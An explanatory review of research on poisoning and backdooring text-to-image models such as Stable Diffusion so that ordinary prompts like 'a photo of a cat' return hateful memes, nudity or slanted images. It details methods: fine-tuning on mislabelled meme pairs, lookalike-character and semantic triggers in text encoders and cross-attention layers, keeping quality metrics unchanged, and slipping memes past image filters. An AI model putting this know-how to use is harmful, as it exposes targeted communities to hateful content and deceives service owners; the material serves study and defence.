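# Poisoned text-to-image models that answer ordinary prompts with harmful images: attacker goals and required access

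## Harmful prompts and harmful models: two different threats

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written prompt. Much of the safety work on these models concerns users who ask for something hateful, sexual or violent and get it. But someone who can alter a model before other people use it can make it answer an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a cat", with a harmful image that the user didn't ask for. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied this threat in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. They altered versions of Stable Diffusion, a well-known family of text-to-image models, so that prompts for cats and dogs returned hateful memes, pictures that fringe communities circulate to attack a group of people.

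### How a prompt becomes an image

Take "a photo of a cat" in Stable Diffusion. The text encoder, a neural network named CLIP in the versions that Wu and colleagues attacked, converts the words into a text embedding, a set of numbers that represents their meaning. The software then draws a block of random numbers, the latent image, which is a compressed stand-in for a picture. A second network, the denoiser, takes in this block together with the text embedding and estimates which part of the block is noise. A sampling rule removes some of that noise, and the cycle starts again. Older Stable Diffusion models need tens of such steps, often 50, while the faster SDXL-Turbo needs one to four, as Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, note. Finally a decoder expands the cleaned block into pixels. In simplified notation the chain is

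image = Decoder(Denoiser(noise, TextEncoder(prompt), T → 0))

where T → 0 is the countdown from pure noise to the finished latent image.

Most systems add a refinement, classifier-free guidance. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

estimate = without + w × (with − without)

In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) set the guidance scale w to 5 or 7.5 in their tests of five image generators. Guidance exaggerates whatever the model has learned to associate with the prompt's words, so if training has tied "cat" to a hateful figure, guidance pushes the image towards that figure.

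The text encoder, the denoiser and the decoder all have weights, the learned numbers that determine how a network turns input into output, and anyone with the model's files can change them. The random noise and the sampling rule have no weights to change. An attacker who wants one particular prompt to produce a harmful image would naturally target the text encoder or the denoiser, because both process the prompt's meaning. In a U-Net, the denoiser design used in older Stable Diffusion models, the prompt's embedding enters through cross-attention layers, where each region of the developing image draws on the words most relevant to it. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a transformer as the denoiser instead. The decoder never receives the prompt, so an altered decoder could respond only to what the latent image already contains.

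### Fine-tuning, poisoning and the two common measurements

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small new dataset. Each example pairs a picture with a caption. The training software adds a known amount of noise to the picture's latent form, runs the denoiser on the result together with the caption, and compares the denoiser's estimate with the noise it really added. The standard error for one example is

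‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy latent image at step t, c the embedding of the caption, and ε_θ the estimate of a denoiser with weights θ. Small adjustments to the weights then reduce this error. Nothing in the procedure checks that the caption describes the picture. If every picture captioned "a photo of a cat" shows something else, the error falls as the model learns to produce that something else.

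An adapter stores such a change in a separate file that users load on top of a base model. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps this file small by storing two thin matrices for a large weight matrix. The software adds their product to the original weights.

Poisoning means corrupting a model through the examples it trains on, whether the attacker runs the training or only supplies data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger may be a rare character, a common word or a combination of adapters.

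Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of generated images that show what the attacker intended. This rate depends on whether a person or an automatic classifier judges the images. Wu and colleagues instead report how closely the images resemble the chosen meme on average.

To check that the rest of the model still works, many studies use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which measures how far generated images as a group differ from real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features. The FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those features in the real group (r) and the generated group (g):

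FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

A lower FID is better. The score depends on the number of images and the choice of real ones, so comparisons are safest within a single set-up. Wu and colleagues generate images for 2,000 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and use the unmodified model's score of 40.4 as their reference. Because FID is calculated over a whole collection of images, a fault confined to one prompt can leave it almost unchanged.

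### Who attacks, and with what

Both threats result in harmful images, but they differ in nearly everything a service owner could act on. A service owner here is anyone who runs an image-generation service on a model obtained from others.

| | Harmful prompt, unmodified model | Ordinary prompt, altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is malicious | The user | Whoever altered the model |
| What the attacker controls | The prompt and, with a downloaded model, any filters around it | The weights, or something that shapes them in training |
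| Who sees the image | The attacker, who must then spread it to reach victims | An innocent user, possibly one the attacker had in mind |
| What a prompt filter can do | Block some of the requests | Nothing, unless the owner already knows which prompt to block |

Prompt filters miss many of the harmful prompts they are designed to catch. Li and colleagues tested three filters on prompts that seek nudity or violence, with each filter set to reject 5% of harmless prompts. A plain text classifier caught about 25% of the unsafe prompts. Latent Guard and GuardT2I, which work from the text encoder's output, caught roughly 40% to 43%. A poisoned model can produce a harmful image from a prompt like "a photo of a cat", which contains nothing harmful for a filter to detect. Blocking that prompt would also block everyone who wants a picture of a cat. Wu and colleagues point out that a service owner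 will struggle to learn which prompt is affected until the harmful images appear.

Li and colleagues propose a detector that monitors the denoiser's internal activity over the first 15 of 50 steps. It caught 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts on average, depending on the generator. Such a detector might conceivably also catch a hateful image being generated from an innocent prompt, but they fitted and tested theirs only on unmodified generators, so their results do not establish this.

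Researchers who design defences against harmful prompts commonly assume that the model's supplier is honest. Xiahou and colleagues, who fine-tune models to remove concepts such as nudity, state this assumption explicitly. In one of their two settings, a provider runs the model online and hostile users can only send it prompts. In the other, a provider releases the weights, and hostile users download them and strip out the protections; for this setting, the paper specifies that the model providers "are trusted". Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, also treat the attacker as a user, one who mass-produces harmful prompts with a consumer graphics card. This is a fair way to study misuse, but a defence can do well in such tests without providing any evidence about a model whose supplier is the attacker.

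### What unmodified models do

Recognising an altered model requires a baseline for how often unaltered models produce unsafe images. Qu, Shen and colleagues measured this for four models of the time in *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) and found that 14.56% of all the images were unsafe. That average combines very different prompts, which Qu separates in a summary of the work, *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (2023). The researchers drew harmful prompts from the forum 4chan and the prompt-sharing site Lexica. These prompts gave between 15.83% and 50.56% unsafe images across the four models, compared with about 0.5% for harmless MSCOCO captions.

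Newer measurements on harmless prompts are close to that figure. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained one model design on seven datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images, from none to 9.6%. They gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. The safe prompts produced 0.5% to 1.5% unsafe images, with no significant differences between models, and Friedrich and colleagues regard a rate of about 1% as classifier noise. On adversarial prompts the rate was 18.3% to 29.2%, and among models trained on the large datasets, it rose with the share of unsafe training images.

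So even when nearly one in ten training pictures was unsafe, ordinary prompts did not produce unsafe pictures. This is probably because unsafe pictures in an ordinary dataset tend to have captions that fit them, so the model learns to produce such pictures when a prompt calls for them. A poisoner deliberately pairs unsafe pictures with captions that don't fit them.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues used human judges instead of a classifier. For ordinary news captions, more than 96% of the images were safe in every category of harm, even though mild cases counted as unsafe and two of the five models were community versions marketed as able to produce explicit content. Among the categories with the clearest breakdown, stereotypes were the most frequent problem, at 3.2%, compared with 0.8% for sexual content and 0.4% for violence. Each figure is based on 250 images, so 0.4% is one image. When the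 captions were rewritten to request harm, the share of images showing the intended kind of harm was 34.5% for self-harm prompts and 89.2% for gore prompts.

The rates for harmful prompts vary so much between studies because they depend heavily on the prompts, how the images are judged and how well the model can draw what it is asked for. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large long, descriptive harmful prompts and found 28% of its images unsafe, compared with 20% for its faster Turbo version. Five multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one system, ranged from 30% to 61%. Some of the gap exists because the diffusion models often produced garbled images, nearly all of which the classifier marked as safe. On 50 prompts taken from 4chan, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled images 80% of the time, and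 still did so 75.5% of the time when the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones.

Changes made without malicious intent can also make a model worse at resisting harmful prompts, so a higher unsafe rate does not necessarily mean that an attacker tampered with it. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on pictures that four classifiers all labeled safe, and its unsafe rate on the mostly adversarial test set rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

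For someone assessing a model, the harmless-prompt baseline of around 1% is the more useful number, but a model can stay close to it after a successful attack if the change is confined to the targeted prompt. If a model returned a hateful meme for most requests for a cat, anyone who tried that prompt would notice at once. In an average over 1,000 different harmless prompts, however, one wholly corrupted prompt adds at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the spread among Friedrich and colleagues' seven models, none of which anyone had tampered with in this way.

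### Why "poisoning", and where the attack fits

The attacker in Wu and colleagues' study has "full control of the fine-tuning procedure" and could in principle change the weights by any method. Wu and colleagues call the attack poisoning because the harm comes entirely from the training examples. The attacker pairs variants of a hateful meme with an ordinary prompt, called the targeted prompt, and then runs normal fine-tuning on those pairs. They treat backdoor attacks as a special case of targeted poisoning in which the prompt must also contain an added trigger. Their own attack needs no added trigger, so an ordinary request for a cat can set it off. Under a broader usage, in which a common word can serve as a trigger, the same attack is also a backdoor.

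The current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025). It defines poisoning as any interference with a model during training. This is data poisoning if the attacker controls part of the training data, and model poisoning if the attacker controls the model's parameters. By those definitions, Wu and colleagues' attack is model poisoning. When the victim obtains the finished model from the attacker, it falls under supply-chain attacks (entry NISTAML.051). Its objective is an integrity violation, meaning that the system produces what the attacker wants instead of what it should. If the attacker had only slipped the same picture-caption pairs into a dataset that someone else trained on, the attack would be data poisoning, even if the resulting model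 behaved identically.

The effect on a chosen prompt best fits the taxonomy's "targeted poisoning". Under the glossary's definition, a "trojan", a near-synonym of backdoor, needs a trigger that is rare in normal use, so that the model keeps working and nobody grows suspicious. An ordinary prompt, such as a request for a cat, is too common to meet that definition. The boundary is still blurred, because one of the taxonomy's examples of targeted poisoning in generative models involves a trigger word.

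A malicious prompt belongs to a separate category, direct prompting attacks, which require only the ability to send queries. The attacker's aim here is "misuse enablement", which means getting round restrictions that the system's owner has imposed. A harmful request to a downloaded model with no restrictions fits this category poorly, because there is nothing to get round. Vassilev and colleagues give different advice for poisoned third-party models, recommending that the model itself be treated as an untrusted component and the application designed around that assumption. Xiahou and colleagues make the opposite assumption about providers.

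## What the attacker wants and who is harmed

Someone who plants a harmful image in a model has to satisfy two conditions at once. The altered model must return that image for the targeted prompt, and it must behave normally for everything else, because a service owner who notices a fault won't deploy it. Wu and colleagues call these conditions the attack goal and the stealth goal. If M_o is the original model, M_p the poisoned one, p_t the targeted prompt and i_t the targeted image, the goals are

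attack goal: M_p(p_t) ≈ i_t

stealth goal: M_p(p) ≈ M_o(p) for every other prompt p

The attack goal doesn't require a copy of the meme. The generated image needs only enough of its main features for the people it attacks to recognise it. Wu and colleagues therefore measure success as an average resemblance,

S = (1/m) Σ sim(E(i_k), E(i_t))

where i_1 to i_m are the images generated from one prompt (100 in their tests), E is a network that converts an image into a list of features, and sim is the cosine similarity of two such lists.

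The attacker wants rewordings of the targeted prompt to work as well, so the phrase "every other prompt" is also too strict. After a model was trained on "a photo of a cat" paired with the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature, its images' resemblance to the caricature was 80.93% for that prompt, 80.50% for "an image of a cat" and 82.05% for "a picture of a cat". In effect, the attacker targets a concept, and the stealth goal applies to prompts outside that concept.

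### Why the goals conflict

The same weights process every prompt, so a change strong enough to replace cats with a meme tends to affect other subjects too. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the FID rose from 40.4 for the unmodified model to 46.80 with five poisoned examples and 160.26 with fifty. The generated images also resembled the meme more closely as the number of examples increased from five to fifty, although the gains shrank.

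Repairing the damage also weakens the attack. When the researchers added an ordinary picture of a dog to the poisoned training set, resemblance to the Happy Merchant fell by 10.92 percentage points for dog prompts, as intended, but also by 5.39 points for the targeted cat prompt.

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, describe the same conflict in attacks on the text encoder. Training pulls prompts that contain the trigger towards the attacker's chosen meaning, while a second objective holds ordinary prompts in place. The chosen meaning hardly moves, so the distortion builds up in prompts with similar meanings. One backdoor they studied makes images black and white whenever the prompt contains a trigger character. With that backdoor, people who asked for a black-and-white photo without the trigger could get a colour one.

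Chen and Zhu measured the distortion of a prompt x as

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_bd(x))

where f_clean and f_bd are the embeddings from the original and the backdoored encoder. Average drift was 9.43 times as high for prompts about black-and-white images as for matched neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that produced blurred images and 1.50 for one that produced dogs. As with FID, an average over a general test set hides such local damage, and Chen and Zhu call earlier findings of negligible damage a "statistical illusion". For an attacker, though, the illusion may be enough if the service owner runs only general tests.

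### Choosing the victim

An attacker who wants to hurt a particular community would choose a prompt that its members are likely to type, rather than one about cats or dogs, which are convenient subjects for an experiment. Wu and colleagues give the example of "a photo of a kippah", the head covering worn by Jewish men, paired with the Happy Merchant. In their conference talk, they describe an attacker who edits a model and uploads it to a public repository. Someone building a service downloads it without knowing about the change, and a Jewish user who asks for a kippah receives the caricature. An attacker could find suitable prompts in user surveys or public collections of prompts.

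They deliberately left this pairing untested to limit misuse. The evidence for it is indirect. The method worked with both cats and dogs and with all four memes they tried, and nothing in it depends on the subject of the prompt.

Both goals are also easier to achieve together if the prompt matters to one community and is rare elsewhere. Suppose that one request in 10,000 activates the attack. An owner who inspects the results of 1,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 90% chance of missing it ((1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90). A service that handles a million requests a day would return about 100 harmful images daily, most of them to the people the attacker targeted.

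The user who receives the image suffers the most direct harm. Wu and colleagues describe this harm as emotional distress and reinforced discrimination, caused by an image that the user receives after asking for something about their own identity. They argue that this harm occurs but did not measure it, since their evaluation was fully automated and involved nobody from the communities that the memes attack.

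The service owner loses its reputation and its users' trust. Users can't tell that an outsider altered the model, so they will probably blame the company whose name is on the website. Wu and colleagues also count bystanders among the victims. Someone outside the targeted community may mistake the picture for an odd cartoon, and might even share it before learning what it means and feeling disturbed.

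Some attackers prefer that the victim never notices. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who wants to spread propaganda. The altered model still generates what the prompt describes, but changes features that the prompt leaves open. This made the chosen bias four to eight times as frequent, and the attack cost between $12 and $18. A user who checks the image against the prompt finds nothing wrong. Unlike a hateful meme, which hurts because someone recognises it, these images do harm through their accumulated effect on many viewers.

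### Why hateful memes suit this attacker better than nudity

Wu and colleagues also made a model produce naked figures from a cat prompt, so the method isn't limited to memes. But nudity in place of a cat would alarm almost any tester, and image filters commonly check for nudity. A hateful meme can get past a filter and a reviewer who has never seen it, and still hurt the person it targets.

The safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion passed Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that far-right groups have adopted. This is probably because the checker compares images with 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "porn". A broader classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* detects unsafe images with over 90% accuracy across five categories, including hate, but it reached only 44.19% on hateful memes.

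Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, compared eight classifiers on about 10,000 images that they had labelled by hand. They scored each one by F1, which combines missed images and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe images the classifier flagged, FP is the number of safe images it flagged, and FN is the number of unsafe images it missed. A perfect score is 1. Five of the classifiers covered hateful content, and Q16 scored highest on it, at 0.533. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that interprets images, scored 0.423 on hate and 0.847 on sexual content. The other three scored 0.210 to 0.292 on hate and 0.757 to 0.780 on sexual content.

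Classifiers with low F1 scores can make very different errors. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images, fewer than Q16's 30.6%, but flagged 42.5% of the safe ones in the same category. Those safe images came from searches for hate-related terms, so they were harder to judge than everyday pictures. A filter would probably raise fewer false alarms in normal use. For this attack, missed images matter more than false alarms. Fifty-eight hateful images got past both classifiers, including pictures of the Happy Merchant and of swastika tattoos.

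Q16 and GPT-4V also scored lower on AI-generated images than on real ones. On hate, Q16's F1 fell from 0.641 to 0.336 and GPT-4V's from 0.556 to 0.254. Some of that gap may reflect a different share of hateful images in the two sets, because F1 depends on how common the unsafe class is.

Newer models may well recognise more of these symbols. Qu and colleagues improved on GPT-4V by training a smaller open model on their own labelled images, which raised F1 across all categories from 0.717 to 0.844 on their test images. But better recognition won't settle every case, because what a symbol means depends on its context. Pepe began as an innocent comic-strip character, and many people still share the frog without hateful intent, so a filter that passes it isn't clearly wrong. A filter that checks only the finished image can't take into account who asked for it or what they asked for. The three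 researchers who labelled the *UnsafeBench* images agreed only moderately on what was unsafe, with a kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

This ambiguity can also help people who want the image. Wu and colleagues suggest that a far-right user might get Pepe from an altered model by typing a variation on "frog", such as "toad". They add that new symbols keep appearing, so any list of known memes goes out of date.

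### What activates the attack, and who has to supply it

Attacks on text-to-image models differ in what the prompt must contain to trigger the harmful image. This determines whether an innocent user can be the victim.

| What activates the attack | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| A secret character | The attacker, or a tool that the attacker controls |
| A common word or a pair of ordinary words | A user, by chance |
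| A meaning, in any wording | A user who describes that particular scene |
| A single everyday concept | Any user interested in the subject |
| Nothing in the prompt | Nobody; any request will do |

**Secret characters.** *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) introduced backdoors in the text encoders of these models. Its attack relies on a character that a person reading the prompt would overlook. In an example from *BlackMirror* (2026), replacing a letter in the word "photo" with an accented lookalike makes the model generate a cat instead of a dog. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) covers a more harmful version, in which replacing one Latin letter with its Cyrillic lookalike steers safe prompts towards nudity or violence.

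People don't type a backdoor's secret character by accident, so the attacker has to get it into their prompts, for example by offering a tool that rewrites prompts. In the threat model of *BadBlocks* (2025), the attacker uploads the model as a benign one and later activates the backdoor. An adapter can also hide a backdoor behind a harmless purpose, as in *When LoRA Betrays* (2026). An attacker who can't get the character into other people's prompts can mainly embarrass the service owner, by producing a harmful image on the owner's site and publicising it.

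A trigger can also be an everyday word. Some users will write the word anyway, so the attacker does not have to be involved when the image is generated. *AutoDebias* (2025) gives "president" and "writing" as a combination that users might enter by accident. Requiring two words makes accidental discovery less likely, but it also reduces the number of victims. A user who chooses a synonym may also avoid the attack.

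In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a prompt's meaning as the trigger, so the attack doesn't depend on particular words. The trigger is a scene made up of a subject, an action, an object and a place, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. Any sentence that describes this scene should produce the attacker's picture, in this case an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

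They change two sets of weights in the denoiser's cross-attention layers, the key matrices and the value matrices. Both multiply the prompt's embedding. The keys help determine which words a region of the image draws on, and the values determine what information it takes from them. The researchers start from 11 paraphrases of the trigger sentence. For each paraphrase, training adjusts a matrix W until its output matches what the original matrix W_clean gives for the attacker's target prompt. In simplified notation,

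L_backdoor = Σ ‖W c_trigger − W_clean c_target‖²

where each c is the embedding of a prompt. A second term uses fragments of the trigger sentence, for which the output should stay as it was:

L_reg = Σ ‖W c_fragment − W_clean c_fragment‖²

Training minimises L_backdoor + λL_reg for the keys and values together. The first term represents the attack goal, the second represents part of the stealth goal, and λ sets the trade-off between them. With λ at zero, incomplete triggers activated the backdoor 77.78% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.85% of the time in the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). At the λ that Chen and colleagues chose, those rates fell to 3.04% and 5.72%, while complete triggers still worked every time. Higher values of λ began to weaken the attack, and its success rate in SDXL dropped as low as 72.56%.

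To test new wordings, the researchers had GPT-5 write 100 sentences with the same meaning, none of them used in the editing. The attack success rate was 100%. The attack works on new wordings because CLIP assigns similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. If two embeddings differ by at most ε, their keys differ by at most ε‖W_k‖ and their values by at most ε‖W_v‖, where W_k and W_v are the key and value matrices. The edited layers therefore process close paraphrases in almost the same way.

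Although the average rates are low, prompts that only partly match the trigger can still activate the backdoor. When the prompt left out the cat, the backdoor activated 37.8% of the time in SDXL and 7.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5. When it left out the yard, the rates were 30.0% and 17.8%. Near misses, such as a dog chasing the butterfly, activated it 8.0% and 6.2% of the time, and unrelated prompts never did. Some people who describe a similar scene would therefore get the wrong picture, which increases both the number of victims and the chance of discovery.

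On ordinary captions, the altered Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an FID of 23.83, slightly better than the original's 24.49, so by that measure Chen and colleagues met the stealth goal. But they also compared the two models' images for the same prompts using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images. The average was 0.33, so the altered model was drawing different pictures, though still good ones. An owner could therefore detect the change by comparing its images with those from a trusted copy of the original, but not by checking general quality alone.

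Most of their targets were harmless scenes, such as a firefighter at work or a pizza on a table, though one was a soldier with a rifle and another a child holding a gun in a school. None was a hateful meme. The training copies the original model's response to a target prompt, so this method can presumably redirect users only to pictures the original model could already draw from a description. An attacker who wanted a meme the model couldn't draw would first have to train the model on examples of it, as Wu and colleagues did. A four-part scene is also a narrow target, since few users will happen to describe it.

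The attack by Wu and colleagues needs only one ordinary subject in the prompt, and extra adjectives make little difference. They trained a model to return Pepe for "cartoon frog". The resemblance to Pepe was 82.47% without an adjective and between 81.31% and 83.64% when they added "popular", "political" or "naked". Their tests used prompts with a single concept, so they don't show how often the meme would appear when the targeted subject is one of several things in a longer prompt.

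Commercial manipulation can work the same way. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), altered models respond to "burger", "coffee" and "drink" with images that favour McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. The researchers chose these triggers because people would naturally type them.

*Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* also includes "extreme bias" models, which can produce the attacker's content whether or not the prompt contains a trigger. Every user is then a potential victim, but if the content is a hateful meme, the model's owner is likely to notice it in the first few test images. An attack that is always active is more likely to go unnoticed when each image looks acceptable by itself, as with the slanted details that Naseh and colleagues added.

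## Teaching a model to answer an ordinary prompt with a hateful image

In their simplest attack, Wu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on a very small dataset that gave every variant of a hateful meme the same caption, such as "a photo of a cat". They used a standard tool's recommended settings. The attack needs no special training objective and no change to the model's code.

### Why a few pairs can replace a cat

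Training minimises the squared error introduced earlier, ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², averaged over all training pairs, all random draws of the noise ε and all steps t, as Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues describe in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The noisy latent image is

z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε

where z is the clean picture in latent form. As the noise level rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows.

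The denoiser receives z_t and the caption's embedding c, but not the clean picture. Many combinations of picture and noise could have produced the same z_t. Because the error is squared, the lowest possible loss comes from averaging over those combinations, each weighted by its probability. For a caption that several training pictures share, the ideal denoiser's implied guess at the clean picture is therefore

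ẑ = Σ w_i z_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖z_t − α_t z_i‖² / 2σ_t²)

The weights w_i add up to 1, and the sum covers only the training pictures with that caption, which in the attacker's dataset are all memes. The cat photographs from the model's original training aren't in the sum, so forgetting them doesn't increase the training loss.

Suppose someone had added 20 memes to the original training set, which had 100,000 cat pictures with the same caption. At high noise, z_t contains almost no information about the picture, so all the weights are nearly equal and the memes would make up about 0.02% of the average. With the fine-tuning set, they make up 100%. The caption also matters most at high noise, because the denoiser has little other information, and every new image starts there. An image that starts as a rough average of memes is unlikely to become a cat later.

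The formula describes a perfect denoiser, which real networks only approximate. At low noise, a perfect denoiser almost always returns the nearest training picture, but *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) reports that a trained model copied very little at those noise levels. A poisoned model should therefore generate new pictures with the meme's main features more often than exact copies, and such pictures are enough to meet the attack goal.

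Wu and colleagues mainly used a model whose original training ended with a "v-objective", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. With this objective, the network estimates a mixture of noise and picture, v = α_t ε − σ_t z. The ideal output still depends only on the pictures that share the caption, because anyone who knows z_t can convert an estimate of v into an estimate of the noise ε, and vice versa. Under the usual scaling, α_t² + σ_t² = 1, so ε = σ_t z_t + α_t v.

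The formula doesn't explain why so few pictures are enough in practice. They are enough partly because the model can already draw faces, outlines and cartoons, so fine-tuning mostly has to attach a new combination of familiar features to a word. Before Wu and colleagues' study, *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) used this ability for a harmless purpose, teaching models to draw a particular dog or backpack from three to five photographs. It paired the photographs with a caption such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with almost no prior meaning.

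Even with the rare token, the word "dog" began to change. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift: the model slowly forgets how to draw other members of the class. To prevent it, they had the original model draw many ordinary dogs and added those pictures to the training:

loss = error on the new subject + λ × error on the model's own pictures of "a dog"

The second term puts ordinary dogs back into the average, and λ sets how much they count. Wu and colleagues' basic attack leaves this term out and uses no rare token. The attacker wants the forgetting that Ruiz and colleagues tried to prevent. This forgetting can happen quickly. In an experiment in *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025), a DreamBooth model could no longer properly draw "a man" or "a woman" after only a few training steps. The researchers had tried to protect those words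 with photographs from outside collections instead of pictures the model generated itself.

A model can learn to reproduce something that recurs in its fine-tuning pictures even when the captions don't mention it. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that left the toy out. The toy then appeared in all the images they generated from plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". In the meme attack, the recurring features come with a recurring caption, so the model can link them to a word, although the effect also reaches other prompts.

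### Five to fifty pairs

Wu and colleagues ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion v2 with four memes: Pepe the Frog, the Happy Merchant, Porky and Sheeeit. They targeted either the concept "cat" or "dog". For each combination of meme and concept, they fine-tuned the model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 pairs, then generated 100 images from the targeted prompt. The results below are for "cat", and the dog results led to the same conclusions.

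Their main measurement is the average resemblance S introduced earlier. The network that turns each image into a list of features is the image encoder of BLIP, a model trained on pictures and their descriptions. For two such lists a and b, the cosine similarity is

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and Wu and colleagues report it as a percentage. They also tried CLIP in place of BLIP and got similar results.

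With five pairs, images from the cat prompt scored 77.31% against the Happy Merchant but 52.85% against Pepe. The Happy Merchant score rose to as much as 81.34% with more pairs. At 20 pairs, the images closely resembled the intended meme in all four cases, so Wu and colleagues used 20 for most of their later tests.

The Pepe images changed gradually. With five pairs, some still showed realistic cats, while others showed cartoon cats. With fifty, the ears and whiskers had almost disappeared and Pepe's red lips were prominent.

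Wu and colleagues kept the number of passes through the dataset fixed, so a model trained on 50 pairs also received ten times as many training examples in total as one trained on five. Because variety and the amount of training increased together, these results don't establish how many hateful pictures an attacker needs. When the researchers reduced the number of passes, the attack remained fairly effective in some cases, and adding pairs made up for some of the lost training.

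It is unclear why the Happy Merchant was so much easier to teach than Pepe. Wu and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion learns some visual features more easily than others, but they didn't investigate this. The choice of prompt also matters. With five pairs, Pepe scored 49.32% when the targeted concept was "dog" and 84.86% when it was "cartoon frog". The model already associates "cartoon frog" with images that resemble Pepe, so there is less to overwrite. Similarly, Ruiz and colleagues avoided common words for their new subjects because a model first has to separate such words from their original meanings.

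### How to read a similarity of 80%

The score of 81.34% is an average over the 100 images, not the share of them that showed the meme. Suppose that a clear picture of the meme scores 80% and an ordinary cat scores 50%. An average of 65% could then mean that half the images show the meme and half show ordinary cats, or that every image shows a cat with a few of the meme's features. These outcomes would be very different for users. To calculate an attack success rate, someone would have to decide whether the meme is recognisable in each image and count the images where it is.

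Wu and colleagues used BLIP to classify whether each image showed the requested animal. Its accuracy fell as they added pairs, which confirms that the cats were disappearing. But an image that no longer looks like a cat isn't necessarily a recognisable meme, so BLIP's accuracy doesn't measure the attack's success rate either.

Images of unrelated subjects also score well above zero on this scale. Wu and colleagues used the same BLIP features to compare the unmodified model's images for different prompts. Even cats and trucks scored 60.49% in the paper, and 62.23% in the slides for their conference talk. The other comparisons between unmodified images in this table also come from the slides.

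| What BLIP compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model: cat images with other cat images | 86.67% |
| Unmodified model: cat images with dog images | 74.57% |
| Unmodified model: cat images with truck images | 60.49% |
| Five Happy Merchant pairs: images for "cat" with the meme | 77.31% |
| Highest reported Happy Merchant score in the basic attack | 81.34% |
| Five Pepe pairs: images for "cat" with the meme | 52.85% |

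The Happy Merchant results are strong by this measure. The generated images score 81.34% for similarity to the meme, which is higher than the unmodified model's score for cats and dogs and nearly as high as its score for cats compared with one another. Pepe's 52.85% is lower than the score for cats and trucks, so five pairs were at most partially successful for Pepe.

The comparison is only approximate, because the first three rows compare many generated images with one another, while the last three compare generated images with a single drawing. Wu and colleagues also don't report the score of the unmodified model's cats against each meme. For Pepe, that score is probably below 50%, given the 49.32% for "dog" after five pairs. For the Happy Merchant, it could be higher or lower. Without these scores, we can't tell how much of the 24-point gap between the two memes comes from the attack and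 how much was there before training.

The training pictures also set a practical upper limit on the scores. The attackers selected only pictures that scored at least 90% against the reference meme, so a model that reproduced them exactly would score at least 90% too. The poisoned models scored lower, which fits the expectation that they would draw new versions instead of copies. However, BLIP was used both to select the training pictures and to score the results, so the scores could favour the features that BLIP detects. Similar results with CLIP make this less of a concern, but both networks learned by matching pictures to text and may miss the same features.

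The evaluation was automated, so the claim that the memes were recognisable with 20 pairs rests on the scores and the researchers' own inspection. The paper shows four randomly chosen images per case, and those of the well-known memes are convincing. However, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic methods can't fully capture how people perceive a meme's hidden meaning. A viewer might recognise the Happy Merchant from a nose and a hand gesture in an image with a modest score, while another image might score well because it has the same drawing style, even if nobody would find it offensive.

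A better test would show people from the affected communities a mix of images from the original and poisoned models and ask what they see. But it would also expose them to hateful material, and Wu and colleagues excluded such people from their study partly for ethical reasons. Trained reviewers could count the recognisable memes with less risk.

### Rewordings, other versions and nudity

The earlier scores for rewordings come from the variant of the attack that adds one ordinary dog picture to the 20 meme pairs. One rewording did better than the caption used in training, so the small differences are probably random variation. As with the backdoor that responds to a prompt's meaning, rewordings work because similar phrases have similar embeddings.

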